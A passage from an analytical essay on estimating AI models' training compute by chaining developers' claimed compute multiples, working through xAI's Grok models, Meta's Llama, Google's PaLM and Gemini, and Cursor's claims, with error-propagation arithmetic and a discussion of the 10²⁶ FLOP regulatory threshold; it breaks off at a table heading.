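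Version numbers are hard to convert into compute multiples partly because a company can choose a model's name after seeing how good the model is. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If so, OpenAI didn't base the number on the size of the training run. It may have kept the name GPT-5 for a model that felt like a new generation to users, and later found one that needed less compute. A name chosen this way reflects performance and marketing, and only indirectly training compute.

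For models up to GPT-4.5, the version number is modest evidence that can support an estimate from hardware, but from GPT-5 onwards it should carry almost no weight. OpenAI's GPU count for Astra, though incomplete, narrows the possible multiples far more than the 6 in the model's name.

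## How do analysts chain a multiple to a known figure, and how uncertain is the result?

Chaining starts from an anchor, a model whose training compute is known or well estimated, and multiplies its figure by one or more claimed multiples:

estimated compute = anchor × first multiple × second multiple × …

xAI's Grok models are the most useful case to work through, because the company put a number on two steps in a row. Musk and his researchers said that Grok 3 took 10 or 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, and that Grok 4 took ten times as much again. Depending on how an analyst reads those statements, Grok 4 took anywhere from about 3.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

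Most of the work in chaining multiples is finding out what each one refers to, because the chain is valid only if they all multiply the same quantity. Before including a multiple, an analyst has to convert it to a multiple of total training compute if it covers only one training phase, and remove any gain from better methods. The analyst then needs to check the result against something other than the developer's claims, usually the number of chips and how long they ran.

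### The Grok 2 anchor

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, based on training time, the hardware xAI had, and statements from xAI and Musk. It labels this estimate "high-precision", as it does its figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The label seems generous for Grok 2, because Meta published its model's parameter and token counts, which leaves little to estimate.

Remarks at the launch of Grok 3 allow a rough check of the anchor. In a loose retelling of the livestream, Business Today quotes an engineer as saying that xAI could barely get 8,000 chips running at a time for Grok 2, and Musk as putting the number at about 6,500 "effective GPUs". If these were H100s working at 40% utilisation, 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken 110 days on 8,000 chips or 135 days on 6,500. Both are ordinary lengths for a large training run, but 70 or 200 days would also be plausible, so the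 check supports the anchor only to within a factor of about two.

xAI also showed a plot at the launch in which Grok 2 sat slightly above GPT-4 in compute. That fits too, if GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Did Grok 3 take 10 or 15 times as much?

In January 2025, Musk posted that the multiple for Grok 3's pretraining was 10. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that at the February launch, xAI's researchers spoke of 10 to 15 times more compute power than Grok 2. Multiplying the anchor by 10 and 15 gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ and 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10²⁶, almost exactly 15 times its figure for Grok 2.

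Musk's figure of 15 may be a ratio of chips rather than operations. In the livestream where he gave it, he also discussed how few GPUs Grok 2 had run on. Dividing the 100,000 H100s in xAI's Colossus cluster by 6,500 gives 15.4. R&D World also applies both numbers to supercomputers, reporting that Colossus was said to be ten times as powerful as its predecessor and that Musk thought the real value was closer to 15.

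Both multiples could be correct. If Grok 2 trained for 135 days on 6,500 chips and Grok 3 for 90 days on 100,000, Grok 3 used 15.4 times as many chips for two-thirds as long, which comes to 10.3 times the operations. This shows only that the two statements are compatible, because the 135 days came from the anchor.

The launch post, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), adds a different claim, "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", which uses other companies' models as the baseline. Epoch AI estimates that two rivals in the post's comparison table, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten times those figures is 3.6 to 3.8 × 10²⁶, between the two results from Grok 2. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their models' compute, so xAI had to estimate the baseline as any outsider would.

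For a check that does not use the anchor, suppose that 100,000 H100s ran for three months at 40% of their 16-bit peak:

100,000 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is ten times the anchor, though the dates allow for a higher figure. xAI brought Colossus online over Labor Day weekend in September 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and Teslarati reports that Grok 3 finished pretraining in early January. A run that started immediately and used every chip for the whole four months could have reached 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, or 14 times the anchor. The second 100,000 GPUs add little to this because xAI took 92 days to install them, so they were ready in early December at the earliest.

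R&D World also reports around 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3, which would be 83 days on 100,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, that gives 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, again close to ten times the anchor.

All these calculations assume 16-bit arithmetic, and the check is much weaker without that assumption. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in an 8-bit format. If xAI trained Grok 3 that way, 100,000 chips at 30% utilisation would perform 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Other combinations of time and utilisation give the same number, so the match does not prove that Epoch AI calculated it this way. The hardware evidence therefore supports a multiple of 10 if xAI used 16-bit numbers and 15 if it used 8-bit ones.

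On balance, 3 × 10²⁶ is the better estimate for Grok 3's pretraining, because Musk's January post tied the multiple of 10 to pretraining, while the multiple of 15 can be explained as a count of chips. But 4.6 × 10²⁶ is still quite possible.

### What xAI said about Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the claims about its compute are harder to reconcile. Three of them stand in a single passage of the launch post, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), under the heading "Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning":

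- xAI ran reinforcement learning on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs "at pretraining scale".
- New infrastructure and algorithms increased the "compute efficiency" of training sixfold.
- The training run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously".

The opening slide of the Grok 4 launch livestream showed equal pretraining compute for Grok 3 and Grok 4. Musk then said that training had increased by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4, according to Buntz (2025) in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, which quotes him as saying, "It's 100 times more training than Grok 2."

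Taken literally, Musk's statement means that Grok 4 used 100 times Grok 2's 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 17 times Grok 2's compute and a sixth of the literal figure.

xAI did not have the hardware for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the time available. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 200,000 H100s would need about 440 days, and only six months passed between the end of Grok 3's pretraining and Grok 4's release. In those six months the full cluster could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. An 8-bit format would double that, and Grok 4 might also have inherited Grok 3's pretraining, so the total could just about approach Musk's number. But xAI would have had to use all 200,000 chips from January, with no time for experiments, and keep them as busy in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. Reinforcement learning typically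 achieves a much lower utilisation.

### A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning alone

The statements are consistent if the second factor of ten applies only to reinforcement learning. Let P be Grok 3's pretraining compute, and suppose that its reinforcement learning took another 0.1P. Grok 4 has the same pretraining compute, as the slide shows, and ten times as much reinforcement learning compute, which is 1P, or "pretraining scale". Grok 3's total is then 1.1P and Grok 4's is 2P, so total compute grew by a factor of about 1.8.

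If P is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 4 took 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 20 times as much as Grok 2. Musk's figure of 100 is the product of a tenfold increase in pretraining and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Both factors may be correct, but their product doesn't measure the growth of any quantity, because each factor applies to a different kind of training.

Other remarks at the launch suggest the same. Buntz quotes Tony Wu, a research scientist at xAI, saying the company was "putting a lot of compute into reasoning and RL" for the new model. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, said that Colossus had enabled ten times more reinforcement-learning compute than any rival model had. That comparison with rivals adds another baseline for the factor of ten. The phrase "than had been used previously" could refer to xAI's own earlier models or to everyone's.

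It is less clear how xAI measured "pretraining scale". If it meant chip-hours, reinforcement learning would involve fewer operations than pretraining, because chips do less arithmetic per hour while generating text. If utilisation were a third as high, the same number of chip-hours would add only P/3, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Is the sixfold efficiency gain inside the multiple?

xAI's efficiency gain could be part of the factor of ten or come on top of it. If it comes on top, reinforcement learning used ten times as many operations, each doing more good than before, and the effective compute of that phase grew sixtyfold. Raw compute is still 2P in total.

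If the tenfold increase includes the sixfold efficiency gain, the number of operations grew by a factor of only 10/6, or about 1.7. Reinforcement learning then went from 0.1P to about 0.17P, for a total of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is consistent with "pretraining scale" if xAI also measured that in effective compute, since six times 0.17P is about P.

Third, much of the gain may have come from using the chips better. Reinforcement learning has more room for this than pretraining because its utilisation starts lower. If better infrastructure let each chip perform six times as many operations per hour, xAI could do ten times the operations in 1.7 times the chip-hours. The chips would still have performed all of those operations, so the total would again be 2P.

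xAI's wording favours the readings with ten times the operations. "Training on" more compute most naturally describes the amount used, and Ba credited the larger cluster for the increase. But xAI listed infrastructure and algorithms together in one sentence, and nobody outside the company can separate them.

The table gives the total for each reading, using both estimates of Grok 3's pretraining:

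| Reading of the Grok 4 claims | If Grok 3 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | If Grok 3 took 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All training grew tenfold | 3 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Reinforcement learning matched pretraining in operations | 6 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| It matched pretraining in chip-hours, at a third of the utilisation | 4 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| The sixfold gain is part of the tenfold increase | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |

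Every row except the first falls between 3.5 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶. The argument about the sixfold gain changes the result by less than a factor of two, because it affects only the reinforcement learning. Whether the multiple covers one phase or all of them changes the result by a factor of five or more.

### Testing Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4

Epoch AI's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP falls in the middle of the plausible range. In a separate analysis of the resources behind Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours. Dividing the operations by the time shows how fast each chip must have worked:

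5 × 10²⁶ / (246 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

That is 57% of an H100's 16-bit peak or 29% of its 8-bit peak. Large runs usually reach 30 to 50% of peak, and a run with a lot of reinforcement learning should be near the bottom of that range or below it, so the 8-bit reading is more plausible. This is an inference from the two published numbers, because Epoch AI's explanation of the estimate doesn't give the number format or the utilisation.

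The estimates of 246 million GPU-hours and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP may also come from different calculations. If Grok 3 took 200 million GPU-hours, as R&D World reports, and Grok 4 inherited that pretraining, then a total of 246 million leaves 46 million for reinforcement learning, less than a quarter of the pretraining time. If both phases took equal time, the total would be 400 million GPU-hours. At that total, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 35% of the 16-bit peak, so there would be no need to assume 8-bit arithmetic.

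Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 raises a similar problem. Subtracting it (4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP) from the Grok 4 estimate (5 × 10²⁶) leaves 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok 4's reinforcement learning. That is 9% of pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with "pretraining scale". Epoch AI published the two estimates at different times and rounded the second, so the difference between them is a poor estimate of the reinforcement learning compute.

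Epoch AI derived its figure of 246 million chip-hours from what was known about Grok 3's training and from assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant. Its estimates of cost, electricity, water and emissions all depend on that figure. At about $2 per chip-hour, training cost $490 million, and with the power draw Epoch AI assumes, it used 310 gigawatt-hours. If training actually took 400 million chip-hours, it cost about $800 million, and the other estimates would also rise by about 60%.

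### How error grows along a chain

Errors in compute estimates are best expressed as factors. An estimate that is "good to a factor of 2" means that the truth probably lies between half and twice the stated value. When an analyst multiplies several such numbers, the logarithms of the errors add up. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The combined factor is

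F = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²))

where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the factors for the anchor and the two multiples. If all three are 2, each logarithm is 0.69 and F is about 3.3. A chain that gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then have a range from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.7 × 10²⁷.

If the errors are all in the same direction, the factors multiply to give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Usually the errors are only partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the combined factor is about 5.5.

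The least certain figure in a chain largely determines how uncertain the result is. If the multiple is uncertain by a factor of 2 and the anchor by a factor of 1.3, the result is uncertain by a factor of 2.1, so even a perfect anchor would hardly improve it. For Grok 3, an analyst would learn more from finding out whether the multiple of 15 refers to the number of chips than from refining the estimate for Grok 2.

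The formula accounts for errors in the numbers but not for mistakes about what they mean, so a carefully calculated range can still miss the true value. If Musk's 100 is read literally, a factor of 3.3 gives a range from 9 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP, which excludes Epoch AI's estimate and nearly every entry in the table outside the first row. When a claim has two plausible readings, it is better to calculate a separate range for each than to combine them, because hardly anyone thinks the true value in this case lies between 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁷.

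### Why the errors lean upwards

Rounding introduces error even when a developer isn't trying to mislead. A developer that rounds to the nearest five will say "ten" for anything from 7.5 to 12.5. If "an order of magnitude" can mean anything from 5 to 20, multiplying two such claims can give anything from 25 to 400. The two errors are probably not independent, because a person or company tends to round the same way each time. If Musk calls a factor of 6 "an order of magnitude" once, he may well do it again, and the product would be 36 instead of 100.

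xAI's "over an order of magnitude" is a lower limit, so an analyst who enters it as 10 will underestimate the growth if the true factor was 15. Few other errors tend to make the estimate too low.

Selective reporting matters more. A developer can usually choose from several multiples that are all true, and it has a commercial reason to publish the largest. These were the options for comparing Grok 4 with Grok 3, on the reading that best fits xAI's statements:

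| Quantity | Multiple of Grok 3 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 1 |
| Total training compute | about 1.8 |
| GPUs in the cluster | 2 |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | over 10 |

xAI's post mentions the size of the cluster but gives a multiple only for the last row. A reader who assumes that the multiple refers to total compute will nearly always be too high, since a developer whose total grew tenfold has no reason to describe one phase instead.

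Developers also choose whether to publish a multiple. They are more likely to announce one when compute has grown a lot than when it has stayed the same or fallen, as it probably did from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. An analyst who used only published multiples to estimate how fast training compute grows would therefore get too high a figure, even if every multiple were accurate.

### Circular anchors

If an anchor itself comes from a claim, it cannot serve as evidence for that claim. Epoch AI used statements from Musk and xAI in estimating the compute for both Grok 2 and Grok 3. Its estimates, 3.0 × 10²⁵ and 4.6 × 10²⁶, differ by a factor of 15.3, which is close to the 15 that Musk gave at Grok 3's launch, but some or all of that agreement may come from the statements themselves.

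The same caution applies to comparing Musk's 100 with Epoch AI's 17, which comes from a non-literal reading of xAI's claims, not a measurement of Grok 4's compute. The evidence against taking the 100 literally is the number of chips and the months available, which do not depend on how anyone interprets a multiple.

Circularity can also spread from one company's models to another's. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels the figure speculative. It reasons partly that Opus 4 could be comparable in scale to models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Its estimate for Grok 3 rests partly on statements by Musk, the head of xAI, so his statements have some influence on the figure for an Anthropic model. Similarly, the estimate for Inflection-2.5 applies a claimed 40% to an estimate of GPT-4's compute that rests on leaked data.

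xAI's comparison with "previous state-of-the-art models" could close the loop. Suppose xAI took its rivals' compute from a public database and found that Grok 3 had ten times as much. An analyst who then multiplied the database's figure for GPT-4o by ten would recover xAI's internal number for Grok 3, but only if both used the same version of the database. If the database later revised GPT-4o upwards, the analyst's figure for Grok 3 would rise too, although nothing about Grok 3 had changed.

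To avoid this, an analyst can trace each anchor back to physical quantities, such as chips and days or parameters and tokens, and note every claim used on the way. A claim that turns up twice counts as one piece of evidence. An anchor such as Llama 3.1 405B can easily be traced this way. Grok 2 can be traced only in part, because even the number of chips comes from what xAI's staff said on a livestream.

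### Did a model pass 10²⁶ FLOP?

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so an error in a chained estimate can change whether a model appears to be covered. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model in its data estimated to exceed that threshold.

The chain alone makes it likely, but not certain, that Grok 3 exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten times 3.0 × 10²⁵ is 3.0 × 10²⁶, three times the threshold. If the anchor and the multiple are each accurate to within a factor of 2, and their errors are independent, the result is accurate to within a factor of 2.7. That gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with the lower end just above the threshold. But if both the anchor and the multiple are twice their true values, Grok 3 took 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

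The probability that Grok 3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP depends on how often a number described as "good to a factor of 2" is actually that accurate. If each number has a 90% chance of being that accurate, the probability is about 97%. If each has only a 68% chance, it falls to about 87%.

The hardware is much stronger evidence that Grok 3 exceeded the threshold. 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and xAI had about four months. Grok 3 would have stayed below the threshold only if xAI had left most of the cluster idle or used it for other work. Grok 4 exceeds the threshold under every interpretation in the table.

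Claude Opus 4 is closer to the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's reasoning gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with the threshold in the middle. Its published figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ is above the threshold, but a reader who saw only that figure would not know how easily the model's compute could be below it. It is also unclear which side GPT-4.5 is on, because the estimate from its test scores is below 10²⁶ and the one from its hardware is above.

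Applying one training phase's multiple to a model's total compute can also put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose a developer's old model used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its successor used ten times as much compute for reasoning training but only 1.8 times as much overall. The successor used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but an analyst who multiplied the old total by ten would estimate 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the threshold.

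These errors carry over into forecasts. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that there would be around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The projection counts separate training runs, so DeepSeek-R1 and its base model count as one. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3's pretrained model, those two would also count as one, however much reinforcement learning xAI added.

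### Later Grok models

The Grok chain is hard to extend past Grok 4. xAI, which became part of SpaceX in 2026 and now publishes as SpaceXAI, has since described its models mostly by their parameters, chips or length of training run.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) says that training used "tens of thousands of NVIDIA GB300 GPUs". Each chip has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 90 days at 30% utilisation would come to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 20,000 chips and 5.2 × 10²⁶ on 90,000. The range is wide and the 90 days are a guess, but the estimate suggests that Grok 4.5 did not take ten times as much compute as Grok 4.

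The next two announcements suggest that training compute increased but don't say by how much. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) says the model had a "longer supplemental training run" than Grok 4.5. The post presents Grok 4.6 as building on its predecessor, and if it reused most of the earlier training, the total multiple could be barely above one. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a new, larger base model and a longer round of reinforcement learning, so compute probably rose in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, by an unknown factor.

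Multiples of model size have been more common, and they are easy to mistake for multiples of compute. *Musk's Big AI Week* (Tech Times, June 2026) reported that Grok V9-Medium had finished training with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the production model of the time. That implies the production model had about half a trillion parameters, although Musk had said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were built on a base of 3 trillion. An analyst who assumed that the latest Grok was also the largest and applied the threefold multiple to Grok 4 would expect V9-Medium to have 9 trillion parameters, six times the reported number.

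凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reports that Musk announced in September that Grok 4.8 would have 2.5 trillion parameters. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that the model had moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning by 10 November. Grok 4.8 has 1.7 times as many parameters as Grok V9-Medium, but training compute could have grown by more or less than that, since it depends on the number of parameters active for each token and the number of tokens.

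凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Musk announced 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5, twice the size of the base model for Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he said that xAI was training seven models at its newer cluster, Colossus II, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5, which was still unreleased in early December.

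Chaining these sizes to Grok 3 requires an assumption about training data. The table takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3's pretraining and assumes that the same share of the parameters is active for each token:

| Training tokens | 6 trillion parameters | 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as Grok 3 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Increased in proportion to parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |

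These figures cover only pretraining, and they would be lower if xAI made a smaller share of the parameters active. Even so, they differ by a factor of more than five.

The cluster doesn't narrow this down much. SpaceX's May 2026 stock-market filing, as quoted by Willison (2026), states that Grok 5 was training at Colossus II while Anthropic was renting capacity there and at the original Colossus. 凤凰网 reports that the rental agreement covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. An analyst would need to know how many chips were left for Grok 5, and for how long.

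The clearest recent multiple involving the company is Cursor's promise of "10x more total compute" for a model it is training with SpaceXAI. This multiple belongs to a different chain, because its baseline is probably Cursor's own Composer 2.5. That chain starts from Moonshot's Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2.5, took the same amount, and that was 15% of Composer 2.5's total, then Composer 2.5 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the new model will take 2 × 10²⁶. Any extra pretraining Moonshot did for K2.5 would raise both figures in proportion. If Cursor left Moonshot's pretraining out of its baseline, the new model will take 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead. Either figure is well below the estimates for Grok 4, so Cursor's new model could use less compute than a model xAI released in 2025.

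## How have these claims fared where they could be checked?

The Grok chain is a poor test of whether developers' multiples are accurate, because Epoch AI based its figures for Grok 4 largely on xAI's own public statements. A check needs a compute figure for each model that does not come from the claimed multiple. Pairs of models with such figures are rare, and most come from Meta and Google. The multiples in their technical papers agree well with the calculated ones, but a forecast by Meta's chief executive was about seven times too high.

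### Meta's step from Llama 2 to Llama 3

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta states that it pretrained its largest Llama 3 model with almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2. It gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the new model. For the old one, a reader can work out the figure from its 70 billion parameters and the 2 trillion training tokens that Meta announced in 2023:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

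The ratio is about 45. However, the Llama 3 paper puts Llama 2's training data at 1.8 trillion tokens, which lowers the baseline to 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP and raises the ratio to 50. "Almost 50" fairly describes either result.

Meta made this claim easy to check by naming both models, specifying pretraining and giving one of the totals in FLOP. The restriction to pretraining hardly matters, because Meta deliberately kept post-training simple and avoided the more complex kinds of reinforcement learning. Anyone can count the models' parameters, since Meta released them. The token counts come from Meta alone, so the calculation shows that Meta's numbers are consistent with one another but doesn't independently confirm how much compute it used.

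### Zuckerberg's forecast for Llama 4

A week after that paper appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that training Llama 4 would probably take "almost 10x more" compute than Llama 3, as Fortune (2024) reported. Ten times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model would be 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The largest Llama 4 model that Meta announced, Behemoth, came nowhere near that. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its size and training data. The figure matches 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

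6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is only 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3. Meta had roughly doubled the amount of training text, but Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model with fewer active parameters than Llama 3's 405 billion, so each token took about 30% less compute. Epoch AI calls its estimate preliminary because Meta was still training the model, but further training could hardly have closed the gap, since Behemoth would have needed about 220 trillion tokens to reach 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

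Zuckerberg may have had a smaller baseline in mind. "Llama 3" covers three sizes, and the middle one, with 70 billion parameters, took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Behemoth took about eight times as much, which is close to "almost 10x". But Zuckerberg also told investors that Llama 3 was already competitive with the most advanced models, which fits the 405-billion-parameter version that Meta had released the week before.

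He may also have meant more than a single training run. According to Digital Trends, he said on the same call that Meta was planning the computing clusters and data it would need "for the next several years". Meta expected to make $37 billion to $40 billion in capital investments in 2024. Zuckerberg argued that it was better to build capacity too early than too late, and a tenfold increase in total capacity would have supported that argument as well as a tenfold increase in one run.

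If the tenfold figure covered the whole Llama 4 project and the baseline was Llama 3's final run, Meta would have needed another 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for experiments, abandoned runs and smaller models, more than six times Behemoth's training compute. That's possible, since final runs can be a minority of a developer's research computing, but it would mean comparing a whole project with a single run. If Zuckerberg included experiments on both sides, outsiders don't have the figures to check his claim.

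The simplest explanation is that Meta planned a much larger run and later decided against it. Zuckerberg spoke of the compute "needed to train Llama 4", which most naturally refers to training, and he qualified the claim with "likely". A company that has bought enough chips for a tenfold run can still decide to use them for something else. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to use about half of its GPUs for three months on one run. Whatever Zuckerberg meant, an analyst who multiplied Llama 3's compute by ten would have overestimated Behemoth's by a factor of about seven.

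### Google's PaLM models

Google published enough about its 2022 models to allow several close checks. Its claim that PaLM used roughly eight times as much compute as GPT-3 was almost exact. DeepMind, then Google's sister company, said its model Chinchilla had the same compute budget as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about four times its training data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.46 × 10²³ for Gopher, a difference of 3%.

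*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) describes how Google researchers took partly trained copies of PaLM and trained them a little further with a different objective to produce U-PaLM. They calculated that PaLM used about 2.35 times as much compute as a U-PaLM model of similar performance. The totals were about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for PaLM and 1.075 × 10²⁴ FLOP for U-PaLM, a ratio of 2.33.

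By 2023, Google had stopped giving numbers. The PaLM 2 Technical Report states only that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM model but used more training compute. Both can be true if Google trained the smaller model on much more text.

Leaked information made it possible to check. CNBC (2023) saw internal documents that put PaLM 2's training data at 3.6 trillion tokens, compared with 780 billion for PaLM, and its size at 340 billion parameters, compared with 540 billion. The formula gives

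6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

PaLM 2 therefore took about 2.9 times as much compute as PaLM. Google's claim would be true even if the reported size were far too high, because any model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens with more than about 116 billion active parameters would have taken more compute than PaLM.

Google's public announcement presented PaLM 2 as smaller and more efficient than its predecessor, and a reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that training it took less compute. The Computing article *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* made another mistake when it said that CNBC's findings cast doubt on Google's claim to have used a smaller training data set. According to CNBC, Google had called the model smaller, not the data set, and the leaked figures support Google's statement.

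### Google's Gemini models

Google has not published training compute for any of its main Gemini models, so checks on its claims are weaker. In early 2024, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Gemini 1 had used "roughly the same amount of compute, maybe slightly more" than the rumoured figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest version, used 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵. By those estimates, Ultra used 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, which most people would not call "slightly more".

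The estimates are too uncertain to prove Hassabis wrong. Epoch AI labels both low-precision. If each is accurate to within a factor of 2 and their errors are independent, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 6.4. Hassabis said that he didn't know exactly what OpenAI had used, and claimed only that the two models were in the same ballpark. His remark is good evidence against a tenfold difference, but it doesn't help an analyst choose between ratios of 1 and 2.4.

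In the same interview, Hassabis said that a tenfold increase in compute was probably the most a developer should attempt from one generation to the next. Larger steps make it harder to predict how a model will behave and which training settings will work. Meta used about 45 times as much compute for Llama 3 as for Llama 2, but it was catching up. Llama 2 had used only about a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's compute, so other developers had already shown that much larger runs could work. The tenfold limit is more relevant to a company whose new model would be among the largest in the world.

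In its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, Google claimed that 1.5 Pro performed about as well as 1.0 Ultra with significantly less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that 1.5 Pro used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of its estimate for Ultra. That agrees with Google's claim, but Epoch AI inferred the 1.5 Pro figure from test scores, as it did for GPT-4.5. An estimate made this way could be three times too low, in which case the two models used about the same amount. Google's claim is probably true, since the company knew both totals and had little reason to invent the difference, but Epoch AI's estimates add little support.

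Google has said even less about later models. In July 2026, IT之家's *谷歌CEO皮查伊证实Gemini 4已投入训练，有望年底发布* (2026) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said on an earnings call that the next generation of frontier models required a larger base model, and that Google was putting very large resources into training Gemini 4. He gave no multiple. Google gave a checkable ratio for PaLM, said only "more" for PaLM 2, and then said "very large" for Gemini 4, a description that no evidence could contradict.

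### Huawei's Pangu Ultra

Huawei compared the compute behind its language model Pangu Ultra with that of other models. Epoch AI estimates Pangu Ultra's compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its parameter count and training data, and gives the estimate its highest confidence label. That is 0.29 times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The ratio to GPT-4 would be about 0.5, but parameter and token counts are both published for Pangu Ultra and Llama 3, and not for GPT-4. Pangu Ultra is therefore useful for checking a comparison with another open model, but much less useful for checking one with GPT-4.

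### Cursor's tenfold promise

Cursor promised "10x more total compute" in May 2026, and in July it released Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, describes it as the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, so it may well be the one Cursor had promised. But neither company repeated the multiple or mentioned the promise at the launch.

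If Grok 4.5 is that model, the available numbers are consistent with Cursor's claim. Assuming 20,000 to 90,000 chips ran for 90 days, Grok 4.5 would have used 6 to 26 times the compute estimated for Composer 2.5, which is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Exactly ten times would require about 34,000 chips.

This is a weak test, because the estimates for both models are rough. If Moonshot used twice as much compute to pretrain Composer 2.5's base as it did for Kimi K2, the range falls to between 3 and 13. Cursor also said the cluster it was using, Colossus 2, had the computing power of a million H100 chips. At 30% utilisation, the whole cluster could perform 2 × 10²⁶ operations in about eight days, so its size puts little limit on how large the multiple could be.

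Cursor's other well-known multiple is even harder to check. When it announced its partnership with SpaceX, Cursor wrote that Composer 1.5 had "scaled reinforcement learning by over 20x". Two sentences later, it credited "each step up in compute" with making its models more capable, so a reader could easily mistake the 20 for a multiple of total compute. Cursor gave no number of operations for either model, so readers have to trust it even on the increase in reinforcement learning.

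### Which kinds of source were reliable

The table sorts the claims by where they appeared. Each multiple is the first model's compute divided by the second's.

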